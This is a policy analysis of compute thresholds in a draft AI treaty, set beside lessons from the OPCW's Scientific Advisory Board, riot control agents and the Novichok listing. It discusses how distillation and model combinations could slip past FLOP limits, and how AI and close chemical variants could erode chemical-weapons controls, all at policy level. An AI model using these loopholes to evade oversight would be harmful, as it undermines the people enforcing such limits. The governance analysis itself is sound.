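In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. This requires some inference compute to produce the outputs, plus the student's own training run. An ordinary training threshold counts only the student's run.

The same is true of the MIRI draft's count, since generating text doesn't change any model's parameters. But the draft also requires a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP to hand over all the training code and data, and to use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could therefore see that the data came from a stronger model, even though the FLOP total wouldn't show it. They would see no code or data from runs below 10^22 FLOP.

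A counting rule could follow the EU recital and add the compute spent on generating synthetic data. That would count the teacher model's inference but not its training, where most of the ability usually comes from. Adding the teacher's whole training run would be too strict, because even a tiny student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would break a 10^24 limit, however little it had learned. It seems more sensible to record which models supplied the training data and let inspectors treat distillation from a model above the limit as a separate category.

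Developers can also repeat this process, which is called iterated distillation and amplification. They let a model reason at length to get better answers than it would give immediately, train a new model to give those answers directly, and start again with the new model. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. It started from a network with no knowledge of the game. The network guided a search through possible moves. The search played better than the network alone, so training moved the network's choices towards those of the search.

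Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. With the search switched off, its rating was still 3,055, around the level of the best human players. The network had learned to do immediately much of what the search achieved with extra computation during play.

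Go has clear rules and a definite winner, but Ord says it is not at all clear that the method will work for language models. When he wrote in October 2025, nobody outside the companies had seen it do so. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence since then. Developers are training smaller models on more data, which makes them cheap to run, and the cost of completing a standard set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Leaving out one extreme group of models and weighting the rest by precision gives a factor of 27. Both trends make it cheaper to produce good training data.

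Under the MIRI draft, every round of distillation would count as a training run, but the reasoning that produced the data would not. The total could therefore understate the compute behind a model by a large factor. So distillation seems to me a bigger problem for the draft than long reasoning at deployment, which requires the user to spend compute again on every task and does not improve the model.

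### Tools, prompts and combined systems

A better prompt, a search engine, a program for running code, or a long document placed in the prompt can improve a model's answers with almost no extra computation. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that retrieval, which looks up relevant documents for the model, adds little or no training compute but can raise risks that depend on current knowledge. Finding out what a model can do with such help is often called elicitation.

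The MIRI draft deliberately excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Including them would be hard, because they depend mainly on human ingenuity, which can't be measured in FLOP, and a rule against good prompts would apply to every user of every permitted model.

A company may combine models by passing a task through several in sequence, averaging their answers, or letting them work together as agents. Hooker notes that existing policies don't say whether to count each model separately or add them up. The same uncertainty applies to a single model that uses mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts work on any given input. She recommends counting the training of all the parts, because the final performance depends on all of them.

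The MIRI draft doesn't quite resolve this either. It defines AI as a "computational system", which could include several models working together, but it measures individual training runs. Adding up every model in a system would be awkward, since a company could combine them differently the next day. However, the draft's ban on superintelligence applies "by any means", so a combination of permitted models that reached that level would still be illegal. The general rule would cover the combination even though the numerical limit doesn't, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a nerve agent that isn't on its lists, but nobody could test the combination safely as they could a nerve agent.

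### Why the draft leaves inference alone

Scher and colleagues know that their limits don't cover inference, and they argue that controlling it would need "more invasive measures". With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Under the draft's system for checking chips, inspectors could restrict those connections and be fairly confident that a data centre was only running existing models, without learning what anyone was using them for. To control inference, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on.

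AI companies already monitor some use of their models, for example by looking for users who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring is or whether it would stay reliable as models improved. Ord notes that operators can spread inference across many sites much more easily than training, so watching the largest data centres would reveal less about inference.

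The decision to leave inference alone rests on a judgement about the models that existed in August 2025. Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that those models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They say a treaty would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate much of AI research. They also warn that a new method that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning could arrive with little notice.

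That judgement was about the models that existed when it was made, but a treaty would leave in use the models that exist when it takes effect. Governments signing the draft now would have to make the judgement again for models more than a year newer. If they reached a different answer, lowering the training limit wouldn't help, because the dangerous models would already exist.

### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

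All these gaps support Hooker's more general objection, made in July 2024, that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that the relationship between them keeps changing. She called the thresholds then in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. FLOP also measures operations rather than results, so a model with safety training gets the same number as one without it.

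Part of her evidence was that small models were beating large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one.

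Heim and Koessler answered Hooker in the August 2024 revision of their paper. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because it correlates imperfectly with loss, as loss does with capability and capability with risk. But they thought Hooker had overlooked the thresholds' purpose as a first filter that picks out models worth a closer look. A crude measure is good enough for that if it can be taken early and cheaply. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, even though the number of users doesn't measure harm.

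Since then, Hooker has been largely right about inference. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, weeks after Heim and Koessler had predicted that any shift in the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual. According to figures Ruiloba Portilla cites, reasoning models achieved results on three science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have taken ten times the training compute. That gain is within the range of 5 to 20 times that Heim and Koessler had allowed for post-training, so its speed was more surprising than its size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than its predecessor because OpenAI had moved its effort to post-training. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the newer model. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model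 to use more compute again.

Her prediction that thresholds would fail has held up less well. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, more training compute still improves results at any level of inference compute, and the best scores need plenty of both. Ord wrote in early 2025 that inference scaling could "derail" governance by training compute, but by October he had softened his position, saying that it complicated training-compute thresholds and didn't necessarily mean giving them up.

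Hooker's proposed replacement is poorly suited to a ban. She wanted a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, along with an index of several performance measures. A percentile threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady, but it rises whenever the whole industry advances, and the ban is meant to stop that advance. One of her smaller complaints, that vague definitions of FLOP invite manipulation (for instance, over how to count low-precision arithmetic), is easier to fix. Under the MIRI draft, the count is the raw number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

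Compute thresholds still have supporters as a first filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. If crossing a threshold only triggers registration, a mistake means some companies do unnecessary paperwork. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, also starts with compute and adds capability tests as a supplement, on the grounds that tests can't anticipate every danger.

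However, a compute threshold used as a filter can let through too many models to oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached 10^26. Heim and Koessler give the burden of oversight as one reason to raise a threshold, and these figures show how soon that burden could become a problem.

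None of this justifies a ban based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with mild requirements and, other things equal, setting higher thresholds for stricter requirements. The MIRI draft pairs the strictest possible requirement with a low threshold, which is justified only if missing a dangerous model is far worse than blocking a harmless one. The draft somewhat reduces the risk of blocking harmless models, since the Coalition Technical Body may allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology.

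Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, though, the draft uses compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, only to determine who gets inspected. Inspectors examine the code and data, can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying. They may notice distillation or an unusually effective method that the FLOP count misses, which is a good reason to keep the inspection threshold well below the ban threshold.

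## How the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board works

The Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) is a group of 25 experts who advise the head of the OPCW. They do much of the work of noticing when the Chemical Weapons Convention's definitions no longer fit the technology. They can't change the convention, but they can tell governments what a chemical does to people. Governments used that advice in 2021 when they voted on a long-disputed question about what the convention bans. A working group under the board also spent 2025 studying what AI means for chemical weapons.

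### Mandate and membership

Article VIII of the convention provides for the board but leaves the details to the member states. Diplomats preparing for the convention failed to agree on those details. States settled the terms of reference only in December 1997, seven months after the convention took effect, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament.

The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) sets out the board's terms of reference as revised by member states. Any member state may nominate experts. The Director-General, who runs the OPCW, picks the 25 members from the nominees after consulting the states. The selection must cover the relevant sciences and share the seats fairly among the regions. Members serve three-year terms, at most two in a row. They serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, and they must tell the Director-General about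 any activity that might affect their impartiality.

The board enables the Director-General to give specialised advice to the conference of all member states, the Executive Council or individual states, so its advice normally reaches governments through that one official. It reports on new science, assesses inspection methods when the Director-General asks, and helps the conference prepare for its reviews of the convention, which take place about every five years. It also advises "as necessary" on changes to the schedules.

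Only a state can propose those changes. The board may comment on a proposal, but it can't formally submit or adopt one. Its terms also give it no power to make a state hand over information. Even the outside experts in its working groups need the Director-General's approval before they share information with states or other scientists.

The OPCW's regular budget pays for travel and daily expenses at one board meeting a year, and other meetings must be held at no cost to the organisation. Donations cover some of the rest. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) records contributions from Mexico and the Philippines to the board's trust fund. At that session, held over four days in April 2025, members heard ten outside speakers on subjects that included decontamination and finding chemicals with drones. Some members volunteered to draft a report with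 recommendations, which the board adopted on the last day. The Director-General responds to such reports in a written note to the Executive Council.

If a question needs more than a few days, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group with a deadline. A board member chairs the group, which can include outside experts.

### Which chemicals count as riot control agents

The convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it. States must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control. The convention defines a riot control agent as any chemical outside the schedules that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends, but it doesn't list the chemicals that qualify. By 2013 states had declared 14 different chemicals under this definition, and the Director-General wanted a list they could check their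 declarations against.

OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2017) describes how the board assessed which chemicals count as riot control agents. In June 2013 the Director-General gave the board a draft list and asked which chemicals belonged on it. The board added some of its own, bringing the total to 59, and compared the published toxicology of each with the definition of a riot control agent. It did this without setting up a new working group. Eleven months after the request, in May 2014, OPCW's *Declaration of Riot Control Agents* (2014) informed states that 17 of the chemicals qualified. The Director-General asked the board to review the question again in March 2017, and it kept the same 17. It also considered and rejected piperine, the main irritant in black pepper, which brought the number of rejected chemicals to 43.

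The rejected chemicals included three of the 14 that states had declared, which the board thought too likely to kill people or harm them permanently. One was Adamsite, an arsenic compound. In 1999 the board had already advised that nobody should use it for riot control any more, but it also told any country that insisted on keeping Adamsite to hold no more than a few tonnes, and not in weapons. It declined to discuss the legal implications.

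The later advice was not binding either. In *Advice from the Scientific Advisory Board*, an account largely by board members, Timperley, Forman and colleagues report that the Director-General "encouraged" states to consider the list when reviewing their policies. The list gave states a common reference, which they had lacked, but did not oblige any of them to withdraw a declaration or give up a chemical.

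The evidence behind the list also had gaps. Researchers had not tested many of the chemicals as thoroughly as they would test a new drug. For seven of the 17, nobody had yet shown that they act on the nerve receptors thought to cause the irritation, although reports of their effects on people fitted the definition. The board assumed that people would be exposed to low concentrations outdoors and could walk away. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that high concentrations of the same chemicals in a closed room could cause permanent harm or death.

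So a chemical's classification depends on how people use it, much as an AI model's capability depends on how much inference its users run. The board had answered the question it was asked about chemicals, but the question of equipment remained open. The *NGO Statement on Regulation of Law Enforcement Use of Toxic Chemicals* (2021) called on states to work out which devices for delivering riot control agents the convention prohibits.

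### How the board's advice entered the 2021 decision

Some chemicals knock people out by acting on the central nervous system. The best known are the opioid painkiller fentanyl and its relatives. Police might want to spray one into a building to end a siege, and governments disagreed about whether the convention's law enforcement exemption covered this.

The board had been considering such chemicals since 2010, and Timperley and colleagues summarise its findings. Nobody had found a chemical that could incapacitate people almost at once, for hours, without endangering them. Fentanyl is considered safe under medical control, but when it is released as an aerosol, the margin between a disabling dose and a lethal one can be very small, partly because the cloud spreads unevenly and people react differently. These chemicals also do not meet the definition of a riot control agent, because their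 effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. In 2018 the board told states that the technical discussion was "exhausted" and that it saw no value in returning to the subject, because the facts had not changed.

Governments took another three years to reach a decision. The Executive Council postponed a draft in March 2020, according to slides by Dando (2020). The Council recommended the text a year later, and the full conference adopted it on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, according to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*.

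In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), states declared that spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose under the purpose rule. The law enforcement exemption therefore no longer protects this use. States made the decision without changing a schedule or amending an article, and they left other permitted purposes, such as medicine, unchanged.

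The board's advice clearly contributed to the decision, which cites the board's 2018 report and relies on its findings that the chemicals have a low safety margin and don't meet the definition of a riot control agent. OPCW (2021) likewise describes the decision as drawing on the board's "extensive work". But these findings had been available for years, so they don't explain why states acted when they did. The political push came from the 52 states that co-sponsored the decision. The *Condition 10(C) Report* describes a US-led effort, partly in response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

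In a 2020 proposal quoted by Dando, Russia had instead called for an extensive study followed by formal amendments, including to the article that defines chemical weapons. One vote against is enough to block an amendment of that kind, so any of the ten states that voted no in 2021 could have stopped it. After the vote, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision didn't specify which chemicals it covered, and that there were about 10,000 such substances. He had a point, because a list would have been easier to apply, but it would also have encouraged people to develop chemicals that weren't on it.

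States also noted that their understanding rested on current knowledge, and they asked the Director-General to have the board keep reviewing these chemicals, with an update at least at every five-yearly review. In April 2025, seven years after calling the discussion exhausted, the board proposed a workshop on the chemicals before the next review.

An AI treaty could use this kind of decision to clarify its unclear terms. The parties to the MIRI draft could agree, for example, that successive training runs on the same model count towards one total. They couldn't use one to change the draft's numerical limits, because 10^24 FLOP can't be interpreted to mean 10^23.

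### The working group on AI

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the working group on AI, describes how the board gradually took up the subject. The board noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, gave AI part of a section in its 2018 report and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. In May 2024 it recommended a working group. The Director-General announced one to the Executive Council that July and gave it a one-year mandate from 1 January 2025.

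The group had 15 members, three from the board and 12 from outside. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member from the consultancy Accenture, chaired it. Eight members worked at civilian universities. Others came from Google DeepMind, the chemistry software firm Chemical.AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and military institutions in Austria and South Korea. A group like this needs people who know the commercial tools, but some of them will work for companies it may want to monitor.

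The Director-General set six technical areas:

- planning how to make a chemical
- automated and remote production
- the reliability and protection of data
- predicting chemical properties and data
- combining sensor readings
- simulation and training

In each area, the group had to describe what AI newly made possible, what still limited it, and what outside factors might speed up its adoption. It also had to identify signs that might reveal misuse and tools the OPCW could already use, and to assess how AI might affect industry and inspections. The members split into four subgroups, heard 26 presentations and agreed their recommendations by consensus. They used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help merge their drafts.

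Their main worry was that AI could reduce the expertise needed to make a nerve agent, which has always included know-how that chemists pick up through practice. The report finds that AI software can now suggest ingredients, reaction steps and conditions, which lowers that barrier, and that some suppliers of this software do little or nothing to verify their users. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for hands-on skill. Some, known as cloud labs, run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Inspectors may then find fewer of the signs they traditionally look for.

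It is less clear how close this is to a practical danger. In April 2025 Müller-Buschbaum told the board that a language model could propose a way to make certain chemicals and automated equipment could carry it out, with no human involved. By September, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), the subgroup on synthesis had agreed that making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, which limited the immediate risk. The subgroup's more cautious judgement seems reasonable at the time, because a demonstration with a harmless chemical doesn't show whether someone could safely make a useful amount of a nerve agent.

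The group made 16 recommendations. Two call for continued monitoring of AI and automated laboratories. Four concern outside contacts and include compiling a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning synthesis and a set of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions to those tools. Eight would have the OPCW hire AI specialists, use AI to process states' declarations, train inspectors in simulations and map the chemicals that resemble known weapons. The last two would help member states build their own skills, partly by pairing countries that are advanced in AI with countries that are not.

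None of the 16 proposes changing a schedule or a definition, or imposing a new legal duty on states. The report notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. In their presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the analysis as "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the states. The Director-General can start on much of the list without a vote on the treaty, though new staff and software need money.

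The report appeared in March 2026, 22 months after the board had recommended the group. That is quick for arms control but would be slow for a compute limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of fixed size can achieve what would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute 22 months earlier. The group seems to have recognized this problem, at least in its own subject. It concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" and suggested regular assessments by OPCW staff, expert meetings or smaller board groups on particular topics.

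### Part-time experts and published evidence

The board's greatest strength is probably its institutional memory. It could return to Adamsite after 15 years and to fentanyl after eight with its earlier findings at hand, even as diplomats were replaced. But the board's own turnover is fairly high. Seven of the 25 members were due to leave at the end of 2025, and no member can serve more than six years. Continuity therefore depends heavily on written reports and on the OPCW staff who support the board. In April 2025 the board asked the OPCW to recruit more people who know emerging technologies.

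The Board is only partly independent of governments. States nominate the candidates, and many members work for governments. Timperley and colleagues include employees of the US State Department, Britain's defence laboratory and a Russian state chemical institute. A government could put pressure on a member it employs. But when members who work for rival governments agree that a chemical doesn't meet a definition, a state will find it hard to dismiss the finding as a rival's propaganda. The Board's consensus on riot control agents was hard to dismiss for this reason.

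At each five-yearly review, the board can tell every member state what has changed, even if none has asked. Between reviews, it reports to the Director-General each year, and the Director-General can call extra meetings. For AI, the five-year cycle would be far too slow on its own. If training efficiency tripled every year, then by the first review a 10^24 FLOP training run could achieve what would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

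The board depends on what other people publish or choose to tell it, and meeting more often would not change that. This did little harm in the riot control case, because chemists had written about tear gases for a century. It matters much more when a government has kept a weapon secret. In April 2025 the board said that the scientific literature on the chemicals states added to the schedules in 2019, including the Novichok nerve agents, had grown since then.

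## Why Novichok agents were not listed until 2020

Novichok agents are several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Using one as a weapon has been illegal since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical. But governments did not add the agents to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls, until 7 June 2020, in the first change ever made to the schedules. That was 826 days after an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury, and 600 days after three governments formally proposed the change. The Scientific Advisory Board had discussed the agents nine years before the listing, and most of the delay came from governments choosing to stay silent or not to act.

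### What governments knew and what the board could confirm

According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, Western governments knew about the Soviet programme by the 1990s but kept quiet about it while negotiating the convention. Raising it could have exposed their intelligence sources, and they feared that publicising a new class of nerve agent would help others make it. So Schedule 1 did not include the Novichoks when the convention opened for signature in 1993. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing them.

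Information about the agents became public anyway. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, cites a 1995 report from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, among the early publications. In December 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published a book with what he said were the structures of several agents.

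The board took up the subject in April 2011. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), members stressed that nobody had confirmed Mirzayanov's claims and that no scientific journal had reviewed them. Some of his structures fit an existing entry in Schedule 2, so a state making more than a tonne of them would have to declare it. When the board asked, the OPCW's staff had no record of any such declaration.

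The rest of his structures were not on any schedule. States declare many plants that make unlisted chemicals, but they don't have to name the chemical, so the staff could not have told from the declarations whether a plant was making Novichoks. Listing would eventually close this gap. The board had found it seven years before Salisbury, but advised the OPCW only to learn more about such chemicals.

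In a paper for the 2013 review of the convention, the OPCW noted that the board had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of Novichoks. Some outside observers had proposed changing the schedules, but the board didn't recommend it. The board pointed out that the general purpose criterion would cover any new poison, though this didn't help inspectors.

### From the attack to a proposal

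On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. At Britain's request an OPCW team collected its own samples, and several laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly.

Calls to change the schedules began within weeks of the attack. On 4 April Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead states to use Article XV, which sets out how to change the convention and its annexes. Two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the OPCW's Director-General, who has no power to propose a change to the schedules, draft one. Kelle thinks the states making these calls did not fully realize that one of them would have to submit a formal request.

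The Director-General could ask the board for advice, and on 2 May he asked it to report on new types of nerve agent. He also invited states to send what they knew. The board finished on 3 July, soon after a second poisoning in nearby Amesbury. Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess had found a perfume bottle containing the agent, and Sturgess died.

The board's full report is not public, but OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) summarises it. Members reviewed scientific papers, patents and other open sources. They found almost no information on toxicity, no experimental data of any kind for some of the structures, and no current peaceful use. They asked states to share information in a way that would not help anyone make the agents. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged answering. It sent papers and patents that it had cited to suggest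 that Western countries might have invented Novichoks.

This time the board did recommend considering a change to the schedules. The published evidence was hardly better than in 2011, and Kelle says that at both dates nothing available could scientifically confirm the claims about the agents' origin and properties. But the attack had left samples that laboratories could analyse, and these gave the board, which works from open sources, its best evidence.

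The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their joint proposal on 16 October 2018, according to Kelle, 105 days after the board had finished. Costanzi and Koblentz give the date as 25 October, which would shorten every interval counted from the proposal by nine days.

### The simplified procedure and Russia's objection

Article XV's timetable for changing the schedules is part of a simplified procedure for purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes. Paragraph 4 requires every change to the list of chemicals to follow this procedure, and paragraph 5 sets out the steps.

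After a state proposes a change, the Director-General evaluates what it would mean for the convention, using any further information that states supply. The Executive Council must also consider whether the change is technical. The council then makes a recommendation, which is accepted unless a state objects within 90 days.

If a state objects, the full conference can still adopt the change at its next session. States try for consensus there, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. One state's objection can also send the conference a proposal that the council has rejected.

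| Date | Step | Days since the attack | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 | |
| 3 July 2018 | The board recommends considering a change | 121 | |
| 16 October 2018 | Three states submit the joint proposal | 226 | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates it | 285 | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends it | 316 | 90 |
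| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 401 | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts it | 633 | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies states | 646 | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 826 | 600 |

The evaluation came one day before its deadline, and the council made its recommendation on the last day allowed. Russia dissociated itself from the council's consensus but did not block it. Sanders-Zakre (2019) reports in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* that the Russian mission called the proposal politically motivated.

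Russia had already submitted a rival proposal on 30 November 2018. Two of its five parts were narrow versions of the families in the joint proposal, and a third added a single Novichok agent that the joint proposal had missed. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated group of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth listed 14 chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

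The OPCW's staff concluded that the 14 chemicals in the fifth part of Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia had submitted the five parts as a package and would not remove the fifth, so the council rejected the whole package on 25 February 2019. On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's. These objections left both proposals for the conference in November to decide.

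Three weeks later Russia suggested merging the two texts, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. Several states wanted the Scientific Advisory Board to review both proposals and work out a compromise, but neither the board nor the Director-General can make proposals under Article XV. The OPCW's staff arranged briefings for the diplomats, who had to judge arguments about molecular structure, and found that drawings of the molecules worked better than their names.

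In September Russia dropped the fifth part, which was enough to secure agreement. *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), CBW Events' series of daily reports from the meeting, describes how the conference adopted both proposals by consensus with one fall of the gavel. The adoption took a few seconds, and the delegates applauded.

Accounts differ on when the change took effect. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, but the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gives 7 June, which is 180 days after the Director-General's notification of 10 December 2019.

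### Where the time went

Of the 826 days, 226 passed before any state made a proposal. The procedure's time limits account for another 360: 90 for the council's recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before a change takes effect. With no objection and prompt notification, the joint proposal would have taken effect around 11 October 2019. The objection and the bargaining that followed took up the remaining 240 days. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a delay that long would weaken a fixed compute limit by a factor of about 12.

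Secrecy caused the earlier delay. It kept the agents off the original schedules, and in 2011 the board had only rumours to go on and no way to find out what governments knew. The governments that knew most had a legitimate reason to say nothing, since publishing a list of nerve agents could give others ideas for making them. But their silence protected the programme they were worried about as well as their sources.

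Even so, secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Mirzayanov's structures had been in print for over nine years by the time of the attack, and any state could have proposed listing them by citing his book, without revealing its own intelligence. But a state had little to gain from going first. A proposal would have drawn more attention to the subject, which Western governments wanted to avoid, and the state making it would have had to defend claims that no laboratory had confirmed.

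The Salisbury attack changed that calculation by providing confirmed samples and giving the United States, Canada and the Netherlands a political reason to act. Silence also no longer kept the agents out of the news. The OPCW's press release on the decisions made the connection, referring to "an evolving threat from chemical weapons and their recent use" (quoted in Xinhua's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time*, 2019). There is little sign that the schedules would have changed in 2020 without the attack.

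Even after the attack, the lack of a proposal delayed the listing almost as long as Russia's objection did. Some of this delay was reasonable, because the sponsors had to decide which chemicals to cover and how to describe them, and they did not have the board's recommendation until July. But an organisation whose technical staff could submit a draft to governments would not have had to wait for a government to volunteer one.

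The bargaining took months largely because Russia objected in April and the conference did not meet until November. If the council had made its recommendation in the summer, an objection in the autumn would have led to only weeks of bargaining.

The sponsors could probably have won a vote. The day after adopting the new entries, the same conference passed the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, although Russia and China voted against it. By bargaining instead, the sponsors got Russia to agree to rules aimed at chemicals that many governments believed it had used. The deal also included the single Novichok agent and the carbamates, which the council had rejected along with the rest of Russia's package. The sponsors had not sought these benefits of the 240-day process.

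### What listing changed

Listing the Novichok agents changed what states must report to the OPCW about permitted work with them, such as research on antidotes and protective equipment. The existing ban on their use did not change.

The convention allows a state to work with Schedule 1 chemicals at one small production facility, one other facility for protective purposes, and research, medical or pharmaceutical sites. A state already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared site had to declare the site by 2 October 2020 to continue the work in 2021. Inspectors would then visit as soon as possible. States must report each year on what they have done and what they plan, and notify the OPCW when they transfer any of the chemicals to another member state. Costanzi and Koblentz note an exception for laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research,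 medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

These rules make some violations easier to prove. Before the change, if inspectors found a small stock of a Novichok, the government could say it was for defensive research, and the argument would have been about its intentions. Now inspectors can check whether the government declared the site, and failing to declare it is a violation whatever the stock was for.

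The declaration rules apply only to current and planned work. According to former Soviet chemical weapons scientists, Novichoks came from a research centre at Shikhany, in Russia. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new entries would not require a country to declare a facility it had dismantled before June 2020.

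Listing also led to better detection. In 2021 and 2022 the Executive Council approved reference data on some of the newly listed chemicals for the OPCW's analytical database, which laboratories use to identify samples. The board had asked for this in 2018. Kelle says it is unclear how many states had anything to declare.

Industry had almost nothing to lose from the listing. The OPCW's staff knew of no commercial use for any of the chemicals. Australia's safeguards office (ASNO) consulted companies and found no current or past interest in them, according to its *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. A limit on AI training would affect companies with a great deal to lose, so the Novichok case probably understates the resistance a tighter compute limit would meet.

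Some countries took longer to update their national law. Australia changed its regulations in time for 7 June 2020, when the new entries took effect internationally. The United States issued its rule adding them to domestic law seven months later, on 7 January 2021 (Justia, 2021).

### The agent used on Alexei Navalny

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries came into force, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell seriously ill on a flight and was soon in a coma. Germany, where doctors treated him, asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW's laboratories found a Novichok-type nerve agent in his samples. The agent was not on any of the schedules, though Kelle reports that its structure combined features of two of the new entries.

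Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of a gap like this in April, four months before the poisoning. Two of the new entries, 13 and 14, each cover a large family of related chemicals, but entry 15, the extra Novichok from Russia's proposal, covers only one molecule. They thought this left a dangerous loophole, because a chemist could make a close relative of that molecule and stay outside Schedule 1. They wanted states to extend entry 15 to its whole family and to add another family described by Mirzayanov, which shares one feature with entry 14 and another with entry 15. The public description of the agent used on Navalny would fit that missing family, but it is too general to confirm the match.

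Governments treated the poisoning as a matter for the convention even though the agent was not listed. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used one of the convention's formal procedures to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address them. Russia had originally suggested an OPCW visit to the country, but it never took place. A longer schedule would not have solved either problem. It could have obliged any state holding the agent to declare it before the attack, but a state planning an assassination would presumably have lied.

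### Listing families instead of single chemicals

One of the main technical differences between the two proposals was how broadly they defined an entry. The joint proposal described each family by a common core with parts that can vary. Kelle estimates that the two families include about 300 billion possible molecules before counting some of the permitted variations, and have no theoretical limit once those are counted. Russia's versions of the same families covered seven molecules.

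The main argument for a broad entry is that it covers related chemicals that nobody has made yet. It may also help with the secrecy problem. The sponsors illustrated their two families with chemicals that nobody had linked to Novichoks in print, so governments could bring the Salisbury agent under the rules without pointing to it in the text. The proposal did not use the word Novichok, but the sponsors' diplomats made the link in their speeches.

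Russia objected that a family this large might include chemicals not toxic enough to belong on a schedule for the most dangerous agents. It probably does include some. Listing them matters little as long as nobody has a peaceful use for them, because the rule then burdens no legitimate work. It would matter much more for a family that includes chemicals industry needs.

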